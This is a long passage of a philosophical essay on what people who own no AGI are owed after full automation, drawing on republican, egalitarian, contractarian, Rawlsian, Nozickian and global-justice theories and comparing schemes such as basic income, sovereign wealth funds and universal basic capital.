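*Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* argues that a person lacks economic freedom if she depends on someone else's uncontrolled decisions for the things she needs to live as an equal citizen. One could object that ending a gift is not interference. A friend who often buys you lunch, for example, does not dominate you just because he might stop. The paper's account distinguishes the cases by what the gift provides, since a person can easily do without a free lunch but not without all her food and housing.

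Having several owners might not help. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch argues that workers who can leave any one employer but need some employer to live are still subject to employers as a group. If five owners each supported a fifth of the country, a resident could try to move from one to another. But none would need her labour, so none would have much reason to take her in.

The residents could escape domination if the payment became a legal right that courts enforced and voters controlled. Sparks and Jayaram suggest a further safeguard, letting machines apply the rules. A simple automated system is not an agent with a will of its own, so on Pettit's account it cannot dominate anyone. People could know its rules in advance and would not have to please an official. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's loan software may simply carry out the bankers' will. Similarly, software that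 the owner could rewrite at any time would leave the residents as dependent on him as before.

Pettit's theory gives odd results for the farmer in Malawi. The company that ruined him by selling cheap maize did not set out to interfere with his choices, and Pettit does not count market pressure as domination because a market is not an agent. But if the company ran his village clinic for free and could close it at will, it would dominate him, even though he would be much better off. Domination therefore cannot be the only thing that matters. Sparks and Jayaram discuss the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's broader version, which also counts laws and customs that give some people a lower standing than others. It would cover more of the farmer's situation but would make it harder to say who should fix it.

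### Interference that will probably never happen

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply to Pettit that people's freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, the residents have little to complain about if the owner is almost certain to go on paying. After all, an elected government could also abolish their pensions.

A small yearly risk adds up over a lifetime. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the owner will stop paying, the chance that he will stop within 40 years is 33 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the 40-year chance is about 4 per cent, which is probably better than most governments' record.

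Pettit's main answer is that the risk may be low only because people behave. Suppose the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent if the residents keep quiet, but 30 per cent if they campaign for a tax on the owner's wealth. If only the actual risk counted, they could make themselves freer by keeping quiet, which is hard to accept. Abizadeh gives the example of a happy servant who has no wish to leave, but whose master would beat her if she tried. The threat still makes her subject to him.

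Carter and Kramer can accept this. They can say that the residents lack the freedom to both campaign and keep their income, because residents who campaigned would very likely lose it. Both sides would then condemn the owner, and would disagree only about an owner who was certain to pay whatever people did.

In that case the sceptics have a good point. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that if the mere ability to interfere makes others unfree, nobody can ever be free, because any large enough group of citizens could join together and overpower the rest. Pettit therefore has to ignore some remote possibilities, and he could reasonably decide which ones by how many people would have to agree. Abolishing a pension takes a parliament, and usually the consent of millions of voters who expect to draw it, while a generous owner can decide alone to stop giving.

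### Standing as equals

Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, argued in her 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?* that equality is about how people relate to each other rather than how much each of them has. This view is called relational equality. The generous owner gives every resident the same $60,000, so their incomes are equal. But he stands above all of them, and they cannot hold him to account.

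Anderson thinks a society should ensure that people can function as human beings, as participants in a shared system of production, and as citizens of a democracy. The payment covers food, housing and health. The tenant in Ohio also keeps his standing as a citizen as long as elections decide anything. But after full automation, neither he nor the founder in California would be needed in production.

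Full automation would also end a kind of inequality that Anderson has criticised, the power of managers over employees. In a 2017 book, she compared companies to dictatorships because managers can often control what employees wear, say and do, sometimes even outside work. People without jobs would not be under this control, but whether they were freer overall would depend on who paid them and on what terms.

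It is less clear what relational equality requires between the founder and the farmer in Malawi. Some philosophers think that only members of the same society have to stand as equals. Others include everyone connected by trade or power. Even the wider view has a strange consequence. If AGI companies stopped buying from Malawi and ignored it entirely, the farmer's claim would seem to weaken just as his exclusion became complete, because he would no longer have much of a relationship with anyone in California.

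### A productive role

In his 2007 book *How to Make Opportunity Equal*, the philosopher Paul Gomberg argues that people are entitled to contribute to society as well as to receive a share of what it produces. He calls this contributive justice. He thinks everyone should have the chance to develop complex skills, use them for others and earn respect for doing so. At present there are too few skilled jobs, because somebody has to do the routine work, so Gomberg would share that work among everyone.

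Suppose a hospital needs 100 hours of skilled work and 300 hours of routine work a week, and employs ten people for 40 hours each. It could give two or three of them nearly all the skilled work. Gomberg would prefer to train everyone, so that each did ten hours of skilled work and 30 of routine work. Machines would help his cause if they took over only the 300 routine hours, because nobody would have to spend a lifetime on routine work, but if they took over all 400 hours, people would have no work left to contribute.

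In a 2016 article, Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four goods besides money that people get from work: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. They treat access to these goods as a matter of justice, partly because most people spend so much time in paid jobs that they have little chance to find them elsewhere. Full automation would remove that obstacle. People still play chess, though no human can beat a good computer, and they join choirs for the company. Without a job, they could therefore still find excellence, community and probably some recognition from other members, but the sense of contributing to society would be harder to replace.

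Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, defends some government involvement in work because work can affect what Rawls called the moral powers, people's capacities to act justly and to form their own aims. A liberal might object that governments should not favour working over, say, surfing. Place supports a social minimum, a voice for workers and the chance to own property jointly. These measures would let people choose among different kinds of work without requiring everyone to want to work.

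Unpaid care has a strong claim to count as a contribution. A robot might wash and lift an old man better than his daughter can, but he may want to see his daughter, and no machine can provide that. Her help is no less real for being unpaid, but the lack of pay makes her dependent on someone else for money, which is why *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* argues that unpaid workers can be as dominated as employees. People without close family or friends would have fewer chances to contribute in this way.

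Art is a harder case because a woman who paints well but shows nobody her pictures has achieved excellence without contributing much to anyone else. If everyone in a town made art and spent an hour a day looking at other people's, the average artist would get one hour of attention a day. She would get less if her neighbours preferred art made by famous artists or machines.

Civic work may be the work that people keep longest. If the purpose of a jury is for citizens to judge one another, an AI system cannot do that for them, even if it might reach better verdicts. The same may be true of a town council, even if an AI system might write a better town plan. The tenant in Ohio could have a real role in civic work if the council still had decisions to make.

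### Work that nobody needs

A government could also create jobs. Suppose it pays a man $30,000 a year to sweep streets and spends another $5,000 on supervising him, although a machine would do the same work for $2,000. If it gave him the $30,000 without the job and used the machine, it would save $3,000 a year. The job is worth creating if he benefits from working by more than that, which he easily could.

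The political theorist Jon Elster argued in 1988 that people cannot get self-respect from a job that exists only to give them self-respect. They have to believe that someone wants what they produce. If neighbours paid a sweeper extra just to keep him busy, they might thank him warmly, but he and they would both know why they were paying.

Work is not pointless just because the worker is replaceable. If a bus driver resigns today, the company hires another and the passengers hardly notice. She still contributed, because somebody had to drive the bus and she did. Under full automation, nobody would have to do the work. A person who swept a street that a machine would otherwise sweep would not spare anyone else the work, and the street would be just as clean without him.

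By this standard, the farmer in Malawi may be better placed than far richer people. Even if he can no longer sell any maize, his family still needs what he grows, as long as he keeps his land and they cannot afford to buy all their food. The founder in California could live on her capital for centuries, but if AI runs her company better than she can, nobody needs her to work either.

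## Theories of distributive justice: what is owed to non-owners at home and abroad

After full automation, a founder in California who owned AGI would gain nothing by trading with a tenant in Ohio, because machines could supply anything he offered. If AGI also protected her from theft and revolt, she would have no reason to fear him. Distributive justice concerns how people should divide income, wealth and other advantages, and some philosophers have tied it to conditions that would then no longer hold.

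### Whether justice would still apply

In his 1751 chapter *Of Justice*, David Hume imagines a world in which nature gives everyone as much as they could want. Property would be pointless there, as it already is for air, because anyone who lost something could pick up another just like it. Hume also imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them. He thinks common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and that they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

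The American philosopher John Rawls adopted much of this account. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book first published in 1971, holds that questions of justice arise when people make conflicting claims under moderate scarcity. In a passage that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, quote at length, he adds that people must be similar enough in power that nobody can dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that these conditions would hold between humans and AI systems that counted as persons. A similar doubt arises about humans who own AGI and humans who don't:

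1. People owe each other justice only if goods are moderately scarce and nobody can dominate everyone else.
2. AGI would make goods plentiful or give its owners overwhelming power.
3. Its owners would therefore owe non-owners no justice, though they might still owe them kindness.

AGI is unlikely to end scarcity in Hume's sense, because everyone would need to have more than enough. If a founder has everything she wants and a tenant cannot pay his rent, goods are still scarce for the tenant. Some things, such as land by the sea and political office, would stay scarce however good the machines became. The Mises Institute, an American free-market organisation, points out that AI companies already have to divide their computers between training, research and customers. According to *The Abundance Paradox*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, distribution becomes a political choice once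 labour is no longer the foundation of production. People would then have a greater need for principles of distribution.

Overwhelming power is a more realistic possibility, and on Hume's reasoning it would end justice between owners and non-owners. But Hume treats property as part of justice, so the owners would also lose their property rights against non-owners. The founder could still guard her data centres with machines, but she could not call it unjust if non-owners seized one.

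People who believe they owe others only kindness may not be kind to them either. Hume writes, for example, that Europeans' great superiority tempted them to imagine that Native Americans were as far below them as animals are, and so to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

### Bargaining with nothing to offer

The philosopher David Gauthier made this argument more precise in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He defends morality as a set of limits that rational people would accept because everyone does better if everyone observes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories contractarian and contrasts them with contractualist theories, which start from people's equal moral status.

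Suppose an owner can produce 100 a year alone, a worker can produce 10 alone, and together they can produce 200. The owner could claim at most 190, because the worker would refuse anything below 10. The worker could claim at most 100. Gauthier measures how much each gives up:

relative concession = (largest claim − amount received) ÷ (largest claim − income without a deal)

He argues that rational bargainers would make the largest relative concession as small as possible. Here each concedes half, so the owner receives 145 and the worker 55. If machines later let the owner produce 1,000 alone, and the worker has nothing to add, there is no gain to divide, so the owner keeps 1,000 and the worker keeps the 10 he can produce for himself.

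Gauthier's one limit on this is that nobody may enter the bargain with gains that came from making the other party worse off, so the owner could not first take the worker's field. But in his theory people accept this limit because they expect to cooperate, and the owner no longer expects to. Full automation could put nearly everyone in the position of people with severe disabilities from birth, who Gauthier acknowledges fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

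The political philosopher Brian Barry called this approach justice as mutual advantage. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he contrasted it with justice as impartiality, which asks what terms everyone could reasonably accept whatever their bargaining power. He pointed out that people normally think justice matters more, not less, when power is very unequal. Slavery is a standard example of injustice partly because slaves cannot fight back.

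In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that social contract theories confuse the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for. A child cannot negotiate a school's rules, but the school exists for her. Nussbaum holds that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum level of certain capabilities, such as being healthy, learning and taking part in politics, whether or not they produce anything. A country that accepts this for people who have never been able to work has no good reason to deny it to residents who own no AGI.

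Rawls also rejects bargaining power as a basis for justice, even though he borrows Hume's conditions. He discusses the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's example of Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano, each of whom spoils the other's playing. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer the silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks this is clearly wrong, because Matthew doesn't deserve more evenings for being better able to make threats.

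To remove such advantages, Rawls asks what people would agree to in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims. The founder could not use her machines to bargain there, because she would not know that she owned any. Rawls uses scarcity and equal power to explain why people need principles of justice, and the veil to work out what those principles should be. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a related point by citing the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper one that doesn't. People can still apply the deeper principle when the facts change.

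Barry and Nussbaum give the better account of what owners would owe, since Gauthier's theory would also permit neglecting a disabled child whose family could not protect her. But Barry and Nussbaum do not give a selfish owner a reason to comply. Gauthier's theory is still useful for predicting what people with no scruples would do.

### Comparing three distributions

Suppose a country could have any of three distributions, with income in thousands of dollars per person per year:

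| Outcome | Each owner | Each non-owner | Which principles select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | Highest total income, if more than one person in 36 is an owner |
| B | 300 | 30 | Difference principle; sufficiency, if "enough" is more than 25 and at most 30 |
| C | 100 | 25 | Strict equality, if the country has to choose the least unequal outcome |

If the goal is to maximise total income, the choice between A, B and C depends on what share of the population are owners. If owners make up a tenth of the population, average income is highest in A, at 109, compared with 57 in B and 32.5 in C. If they make up a hundredth, it is highest in B, at 32.7, compared with 19.9 in A.

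Utilitarians want to maximise well-being rather than income, and an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Hume wrote that departing from equality robs the poor of more satisfaction than it adds to the rich. If every doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount, A produces more total well-being than B only if owners make up more than about 48 per cent of the population. A utilitarian would therefore almost certainly choose B.

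Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least, so it selects B, where non-owners have 30. Rawls argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would not gamble with their whole lives, though someone willing to take risks might choose A if a tenth of people were owners. In a 1990 preface, he admitted that his argument for the difference principle was less evident than his argument for basic liberties and unlikely ever to be as strong.

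Applying the difference principle also requires knowing what other distributions are possible. If owners are a tenth of the population and the state could divide B's income equally without shrinking it, everyone would have 57, which is better for non-owners than 30. Full automation would remove most of the force of the usual objection to equal division, which is that people would stop working hard. Hume, for example, thought that enforced equality would discourage skill and industry and make everyone poor, but after full automation nobody's effort would matter much. The state would still have to make sure that someone kept investing in new machines and that owners did not move existing ones abroad.

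Hume also objected that keeping people equal would require constant inspection of their property, and that an authority powerful enough to do this would soon become a tyranny. AGI might strengthen this objection. AI could make the inspection easy, but a government that could see everyone's property could abuse that knowledge.

Sufficiency, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended in 1987, holds that what matters is whether everyone has enough. If $10,000 a year is enough, A is acceptable. If the minimum is $20,000, A fails, and B and C are equally acceptable. If the minimum is $40,000, all three fail, and the view needs a further rule, such as bringing as many people as possible up to the minimum. Applying the view therefore requires deciding how much is enough. A fixed amount of food and medicine becomes easier to provide as an economy grows, but taking part in politics may cost more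 when other people are much richer.

None of the outcomes is strictly equal. C comes closest, since an owner has four times as much as a non-owner, compared with ten times in B and a hundred times in A. But everyone is poorer in C than in B. If only equality mattered, a country in which everyone had 10 would be better still, even though moving to it would make some people worse off and nobody better off. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. C is therefore hard to defend unless owners' wealth in B harms non-owners in some way that doesn't show up in their incomes.

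### Why Rawls rejects a welfare state with concentrated capital

Rawls thought wealth could do harm through politics. He gives basic liberties priority over the difference principle, and he requires the political liberties to have their "fair value", meaning that people should have roughly equal opportunities to hold office and influence decisions, whatever their wealth. A tenant and a wealthy founder may both have a right to run for the Senate, but the right is worth far more to the founder if candidates need millions of dollars.

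A welfare state could give non-owners in A the same income they would have in B without changing who owns the machines. If a tenth of the people in A are owners, an 18 per cent tax on their income would raise every non-owner's income from 10 to 30 and leave each owner with 820. Judged by income alone, this seems better than B, because non-owners have just as much and owners have more.

But if everyone spent the same fraction of their income on politics, owners would provide about 75 per cent of political funding in this welfare state, 53 per cent in B and 31 per cent in C. Rawls could therefore prefer B to the welfare state, and even C to B, although everyone has less income in C. The choice depends on whether other laws can keep money out of politics. If the state funded all campaigns and strictly limited donations, B might protect the tenant's influence well enough. In an economy run by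 AGI, such laws would also have to cover owners' control over news, personal assistants and other systems that shape opinion.

Rawls meant his principles of justice for a society's "basic structure", the main institutions that shape people's lives. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI increasingly influences how these institutions work, so Rawls's egalitarian principles apply directly to AI in that role. On this view, a company whose AI decided who got loans or school places could not defend the system merely as private property.

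Rawls's alternative to the welfare state is a property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade. A welfare state helps people at the end of each period if they have fallen too low, while a property-owning democracy spreads wealth and skills widely at the beginning so that a small group cannot control the economy and, indirectly, politics. Rawls wants citizens to be able to manage their own affairs and cooperate as equals, which he thinks assistance alone does not achieve.

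Rawls would spread both productive assets and what he calls human capital, meaning education and skills. Parr (2022) similarly argues that governments owe workers displaced by machines retraining and new job opportunities as well as unemployment benefits. Retraining makes sense while some skills still earn a wage. If full automation left no skills that did, education could still help people vote, raise children and enjoy their lives, but only ownership of assets could give them an income of their own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that giving everyone capital reduces inequality of ownership itself, while a basic income does not.

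Rawls relied partly on inheritance laws to keep wealth spread out. Those laws may act too slowly if returns are high, because one fortune can grow much larger than another within a lifetime. A property-owning democracy with AGI might have to tax large fortunes every year, or redistribute shares more than once in a lifetime. It would also need to spread voting rights in AI companies, because widely held shares without voting rights would leave the founders as politically powerful as before.

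Rawls recognised no natural right to own the means of production. He left open whether a country should choose a property-owning democracy or liberal socialism, in which the public would own the means of production. For AGI, that choice would depend on whether private founders or public officials posed the greater danger to everyone else's political liberties.

### Nozick's defence of the owners

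Robert Nozick would not have chosen between A, B and C on incomes alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about, so A could be just and C unjust. In his view, people are entitled to what they acquired fairly from nature or received through voluntary exchanges and gifts, and victims of theft or force are entitled to have the wrong put right.

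Nozick thought people who accept an initial distribution of wealth as fair cannot object to what others freely do with their shares. His best-known example is a basketball player whose fans each gladly pay 25 cents extra to watch him. An AI company could make the same case. Suppose everyone starts with equal wealth, and 100 million people choose to pay $20 a month for an AI tutor that each thinks is worth more. The company takes in $24 billion a year, and its founders become very rich, though nobody has cheated or threatened anyone. To keep wealth equal, the state would have to forbid these purchases or repeatedly take the proceeds.

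Another of Nozick's arguments is weaker after full automation. He compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, because a worker who pays a third of her wages in tax spends a third of her working hours on other people's purposes. A tax on machines' output takes none of the founder's hours, so she would have to object that the machines are hers.

A common argument that the machines' owner deserves their output is that people should receive what they add to production. Rawls notes that this seems fair at first because it appeals to an old idea that people have a natural right to the fruits of their labour. After full automation, this principle would give the tenant no wage, since his labour adds nothing. But *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property* (2025) argues that only people, not machines, can be responsible for what they produce. If a robot bakes bread while its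 owner sleeps, she gets the bread because she owns the robot, not because she worked for it, so her claim to the bread is only as good as her claim to the robot.

Nozick must therefore explain how people may come to own things that nobody owned before. The English philosopher John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that a person could claim land by working on it if she left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick's version of this Lockean proviso requires that claiming something does not leave others worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. In his example, nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. An owner also may not charge whatever he likes if his waterhole becomes the only one because all the others dry up.

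The proviso seems to favour AI companies. Nozick discusses a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher takes nothing from the sick, because without him they would have had no drug. A company that builds AGI could make the same argument. Nozick also excludes losses from ordinary competition, so the tenant could not complain merely because a machine had taken his job.

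But the tenant also has no land. Until now, people without land could accept that others owned nearly all of it, because they could earn more in wages than by gathering food in the wild. If his wages disappeared and nobody helped him, he would be worse off than if the land had remained open. The proviso would then require the landowners to give him at least the living he could have made from open land. So even Nozick's theory gives him an enforceable right to a small income in a country where nobody needs his labour.

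That income might be tiny. If the tenant could have lived on the equivalent of 2 from open land, the 10 he receives in A is more than enough. G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with no ownership. People could also have owned the land together and decided jointly how to use it. If the tenant would have had 57 under joint ownership, it is hard to see why 2 is the right comparison. Nozick's defence of voluntary exchange is strong, but it assumes that the first owners were entitled to take so much for themselves.

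### Whether AI belongs partly to everyone

AI companies trained their models on books, pictures, code and conversations produced by hundreds of millions of people. Many people conclude from this that the models belong partly to everyone.

The simplest argument for this is that anyone who contributes to a product deserves a share of it. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion words, AI companies earn $1 trillion a year, and half of this is due to the training text. A writer who published 150,000 of the words would receive $5,000 a year. The farmer in Malawi, who has published nothing, would receive nothing, as would most other people. This argument therefore supports payments to writers and programmers, who are mostly in rich countries, rather than shares for everyone.

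Even for writers, having contributed training text supports a weaker claim to a share of AI's gains than it seems to. A novelist learns from hundreds of other novels without owing their authors a share of her royalties. The training text also remains available to everyone after a company uses it, unlike a field that someone fences off. And future models may learn more from text that other models produce, or from trial and error, which would make the human contribution smaller.

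A translator whose work helped to train the system that replaced her has a better case. Her own translations contributed to the loss of her living, and companies often use such work without asking. The novelist's readers do not usually put other novelists out of work. If a court found that the company that built the system had copied her translations illegally, Nozick's principle of putting wrongs right would support compensation. He also suggested that where nobody can trace past injustices, a rough remedy might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

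The claim that AI belongs to everyone is stronger if it does not depend on what living people wrote. No one alive invented writing, arithmetic or electricity, and AI companies inherited all of them. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the political writer Thomas Paine argued that a landowner owned the improvements he made but owed the community rent, because the earth belonged to everyone. In the same way, a company could own what its engineers added and owe rent on the knowledge it inherited. A farmer in Malawi would have the same share as a programmer, because both inherited humanity's knowledge equally.

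Charging rent for knowledge is harder to justify than charging it for land, because a company that uses calculus leaves just as much of it for others, whereas Paine's landowner kept other people off his field. The rent would make more sense for things that owners keep from others, such as land, electricity, chips and secret models. A rent on inherited knowledge would also apply to every business that uses it, including factories and banks, so the argument for it is an argument for taxing large fortunes in general.

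The common-heritage claim gives a reason to share the income from AI, but it does not determine how much each person should get or who should run the companies. Rawls would not need the claim to justify sharing, because if nobody has a natural right to own productive machines, citizens can choose ownership rules that satisfy their principles of justice, regardless of who wrote the training data.

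### What host countries owe foreigners

Rawls did not apply the difference principle to the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asks what rules representatives of different peoples would accept. He argues that richer peoples must help "burdened societies" until they can support decent institutions, but need not do more. He compares two countries that start equally rich. One saves and builds industry while the other prefers an easier life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be unfair to tax the first to compensate the second for its own choice.

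AGI would weaken this example. Once poor countries could no longer catch up, one of them could save as large a share of its income as a rich country for decades and still be just as far behind, through no choice of its own. Rawls could reply that such a country might still have good schools, honest courts and enough food, and that it is owed nothing more. But he also wanted peoples to respect each other's independence, so he would have reason to object if a host country threatened to cut off AI to dictate another country's laws, even if the other country was fairly rich.

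Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, argued in 1979 that Rawls's own reasoning leads further than Rawls took it. Nobody deserves to be born above an oilfield, he reasoned, so people behind a global veil of ignorance would agree to share the income from natural resources. Even if that income were only a twentieth of a much larger world income, an equal share of it would transform Malawi, though it would do little to close the gap with the countries that host AGI.

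Beitz also argued that international trade makes the world a single scheme of cooperation, to which the difference principle should apply. On that argument, the farmer's claim would shrink if AGI companies stopped trading with Malawi. Beitz later argued instead that people belong behind the global veil of ignorance because they are moral persons, whether or not they already cooperate. On this version, the farmer keeps his claim even if nobody abroad wants anything he can sell.

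The German philosopher Thomas Pogge argues instead from the duty not to harm. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argues that rich countries impose international rules that predictably keep people poor when better rules are possible. For example, foreign buyers and courts treat a dictator who seizes a country as the legal seller of its oil. In his view, people who impose such rules have to stop or compensate the victims, which is a stricter duty than giving aid.

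Suppose a host country forbade the sale of AGI to Malawi, and thousands of Malawians died of illnesses that AGI could have cured. Pogge could say that the ban harmed them. A critic would answer that Malawians are no worse off than before AGI existed, so the host only failed to help. The critic's case is stronger if a company doesn't offer its product in Malawi than if a government threatens to punish companies that do. But a government could still defend some bans, for instance if buyers might use the system to make biological weapons. It would then have to consider safer ways to share the benefits, such as selling the medicines instead of the model.

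### Coercion and the limits of the state

In 2001, the philosopher Michael Blake gave a reason why citizens might owe more to each other than to foreigners. He argued that a state's power to tax, punish and enforce property rights limits its residents' autonomy, so the state has to justify its rules to each of them. It can do so only if there is a good reason for any large inequalities the rules produce. Blake thinks foreigners are owed enough to live autonomous lives but have no similar claim to equality.

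Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that a state forces its citizens to obey and also acts in their name. Because this makes them responsible for its laws, they can ask why those laws treat some of them worse. Outside the state, Nagel recognises duties to relieve extreme need and respect basic rights, but not to reduce inequality.

These views protect the tenant in Ohio well, because American law would still tax him, keep him out of the founder's data centres and claim to act in his name even if he never worked again. Blake and Nagel could therefore object to A within the United States. But they could accept A if the owners were Americans and the non-owners were Malawians, as long as 10 was enough for a decent life.

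The investor in Lagos is a harder case because American courts enforce the rules that give her shares their value, and the American government taxes her dividends. On Blake's view, she should be able to demand a justification for that tax. But this would not give her a claim to the other benefits Americans receive, because most American laws do not govern her life.

The philosopher A. J. Julius pointed out in 2006 that, under Nagel's theory, a tyrant could escape demands for equality by not claiming to act in his subjects' name. By the same reasoning, a host country that used threats over the AI in Malawi's hospitals to control the country would owe Malawians less if it never claimed to represent them, which is hard to believe. Nagel could condemn the threats as a violation of basic rights, but he would have more trouble objecting to the inequality they maintained.

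### Citizens who no longer contribute labour

Andrea Sangiovanni argued in 2007 that citizens owe each other equality because they jointly maintain the state, which gives each of them security, property rights and the chance to plan a life. People who benefit from others' contributions owe them a fair return. In his view, foreigners who do not maintain the state have weaker claims, although trade and other forms of cooperation may create some. If only paid work counted as a contribution, full automation would leave citizens who own no AGI with claims as weak as those of foreigners.

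Rawls faces a similar problem, because he calls the difference principle a principle of reciprocity among "fully cooperating members of society". He once wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves, and he suggested counting leisure as one of the goods a society distributes. If the standard working day is eight hours, a surfer who does no work has eight extra hours of leisure, which he has in effect taken instead of an income.

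After full automation, the standard working day would be zero hours. The surfer would have no more leisure than anyone else, and nobody would be working to support him. Rawls's objection would no longer apply, and refusing to pay him would only leave more for the owners. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns describe justice in production as sharing the benefits and burdens of work in a way that respects people as moral equals. If no burdens remain, nobody can be accused of leaving them to others.

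The transition would be harder. If a tenth of adults still had to work as nurses or electricians, and everyone else lived on those workers' taxes, the workers could fairly ask for higher pay, shorter hours or a rota that shared the work among everyone able to do it. Under reciprocity, the others would still have a duty to do their part if needed.

Sangiovanni also counts contributions other than labour. Citizens maintain a state by paying taxes, obeying its laws and taking part in its institutions. The tenant could still obey the laws and take part in institutions, and he might also serve on juries or bring up children. A 60-year-old who worked for decades has already contributed, like today's pensioners. A 20-year-old who never finds a job lacks that record, but she will have a good claim if she obeys the law, votes and is ready to help when asked.

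This broader view is harder to defend if the state can enforce every law with machines. The state then gains little from her cooperation, because its tax office no longer depends on honest taxpayers and its police no longer need witnesses. Reciprocity could cover her only if being willing to contribute is enough. If it isn't, her claim has to rest on something else, such as Nussbaum's appeal to dignity or the fact that the state still forces her to obey.

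The same test applies to the founder, who has also stopped working. The state can run its machines without her obedience, just as it can without the tenant's. She might say that she contributes her capital, but her machines would run just as well if somebody else owned them. Anyone who denied the tenant an income on grounds of reciprocity, because he adds nothing, would have to explain why she should keep hers.

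## Ways of giving everyone a share of income, ownership or control

If the tenant in Ohio has a claim to an income, somebody has to pay it, and somebody will be able to stop paying. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give recipients, from least to most: philanthropy, universal basic income, sovereign wealth funds, universal basic capital, and capital that its holders can switch off. If each scheme paid the tenant $25,000 a year, he could buy the same things under all of them, but his power over the next payment would differ a great deal.

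### From gifts to machines with an off switch

Philanthropy lets donors decide how much to give, who receives it and when to stop. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make gifts to charities or direct payments to particular groups. Its board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026).

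Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline valuation or how it would govern the fund. If the company became ten times as valuable as the baseline, the fund's stake could reach 15 per cent if each step is measured from the previous one, or 41 per cent if every step is measured from the baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so recipients will only be beneficiaries unless its unpublished rules give them some rights.

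A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. Voters can defend it at elections and courts can make officials pay what the law requires, but parliament can change the law. Inflation also reduces the payment's value if parliament doesn't raise it. In December 2010 Iran began paying nearly every citizen 455,000 rials a month. The government left the amount unchanged for more than a decade, and inflation reduced its purchasing power to about a tenth of the original level.

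Universal basic services are free public services that cover all basic needs. Trammell and Ho compare them to the Norwegian or Swedish welfare state with food and housing added. Inflation does not reduce the value of services such as housing to the people who use them, though a government can let their quality decline. But recipients cannot save the services or use them to pay a lawyer, move abroad or support a new political party.

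Through a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies and distributes the returns. It can vote at shareholders' meetings, and it receives dividends even if the companies relocate. Citizens influence the fund only through the government they elect, and that government could sell the shares or use its voting rights for its own purposes.

Universal basic capital gives each person their own assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, and they receive the dividends and cast the votes themselves. To take the shares back, a government would have to confiscate property, which is usually harder than trimming a benefit. Britain opened investment accounts for children born between September 2002 and January 2011, usually with £250 or more from the state. A new government then ended the scheme for children born later, but those who already had accounts kept them.

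The United States has a small scheme of this kind. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. By the child's eighteenth birthday, the deposit would grow to about $2,400 at a 5 per cent annual return, or $26,600 at 20 per cent. The larger sum would then yield about $5,300 a year at that rate. People born before 2025 get no deposit, including 20-year-olds who cannot find a first job today.

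In the most extreme arrangement, each citizen owns particular machines and has a device that can direct them, shut them down or destroy them. People could then halt production, as strikers do now. Trammell and Ho describe these "kill switches" mainly to show what full control over capital would mean.

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or give away. People could run AI agents on their share for their own projects, as Sharp and colleagues hope they would under universal basic agency. If citizens together held half of a country's computing power and companies had to rent it from them, they could also refuse to rent it out, though this would work only if data centre operators respected the refusal.

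| Scheme | Who can revoke it | Income | Influence | Leverage | Are excluded countries covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | Whatever the donors choose | None | None | If the donors wish |
| Universal basic income | Parliament, or inflation | A set amount | Through elections | None of its own | No |
| Universal basic services | Parliament | Goods only | Through elections | None of its own | No |
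| Sovereign wealth fund | The government that owns it, or the countries where it invests | Varies with returns | Through elections and the state's shareholder votes | Some, held by the state | Only if they have a fund of their own |
| Universal basic capital | A government willing to confiscate or heavily tax it | Varies with returns | One small shareholder vote each | Little, unless holders act together | Only if a host includes them |
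| Guaranteed computing power | Whoever runs or regulates the data centres | What others will pay for it | Through what holders do with it | Little, unless their joint share is large | Only if a host allows it |
| Capital with off switches | Whoever can disable the switches | Varies with returns | As for basic capital | High, if the machines are hard to replace | Only if a host includes them |

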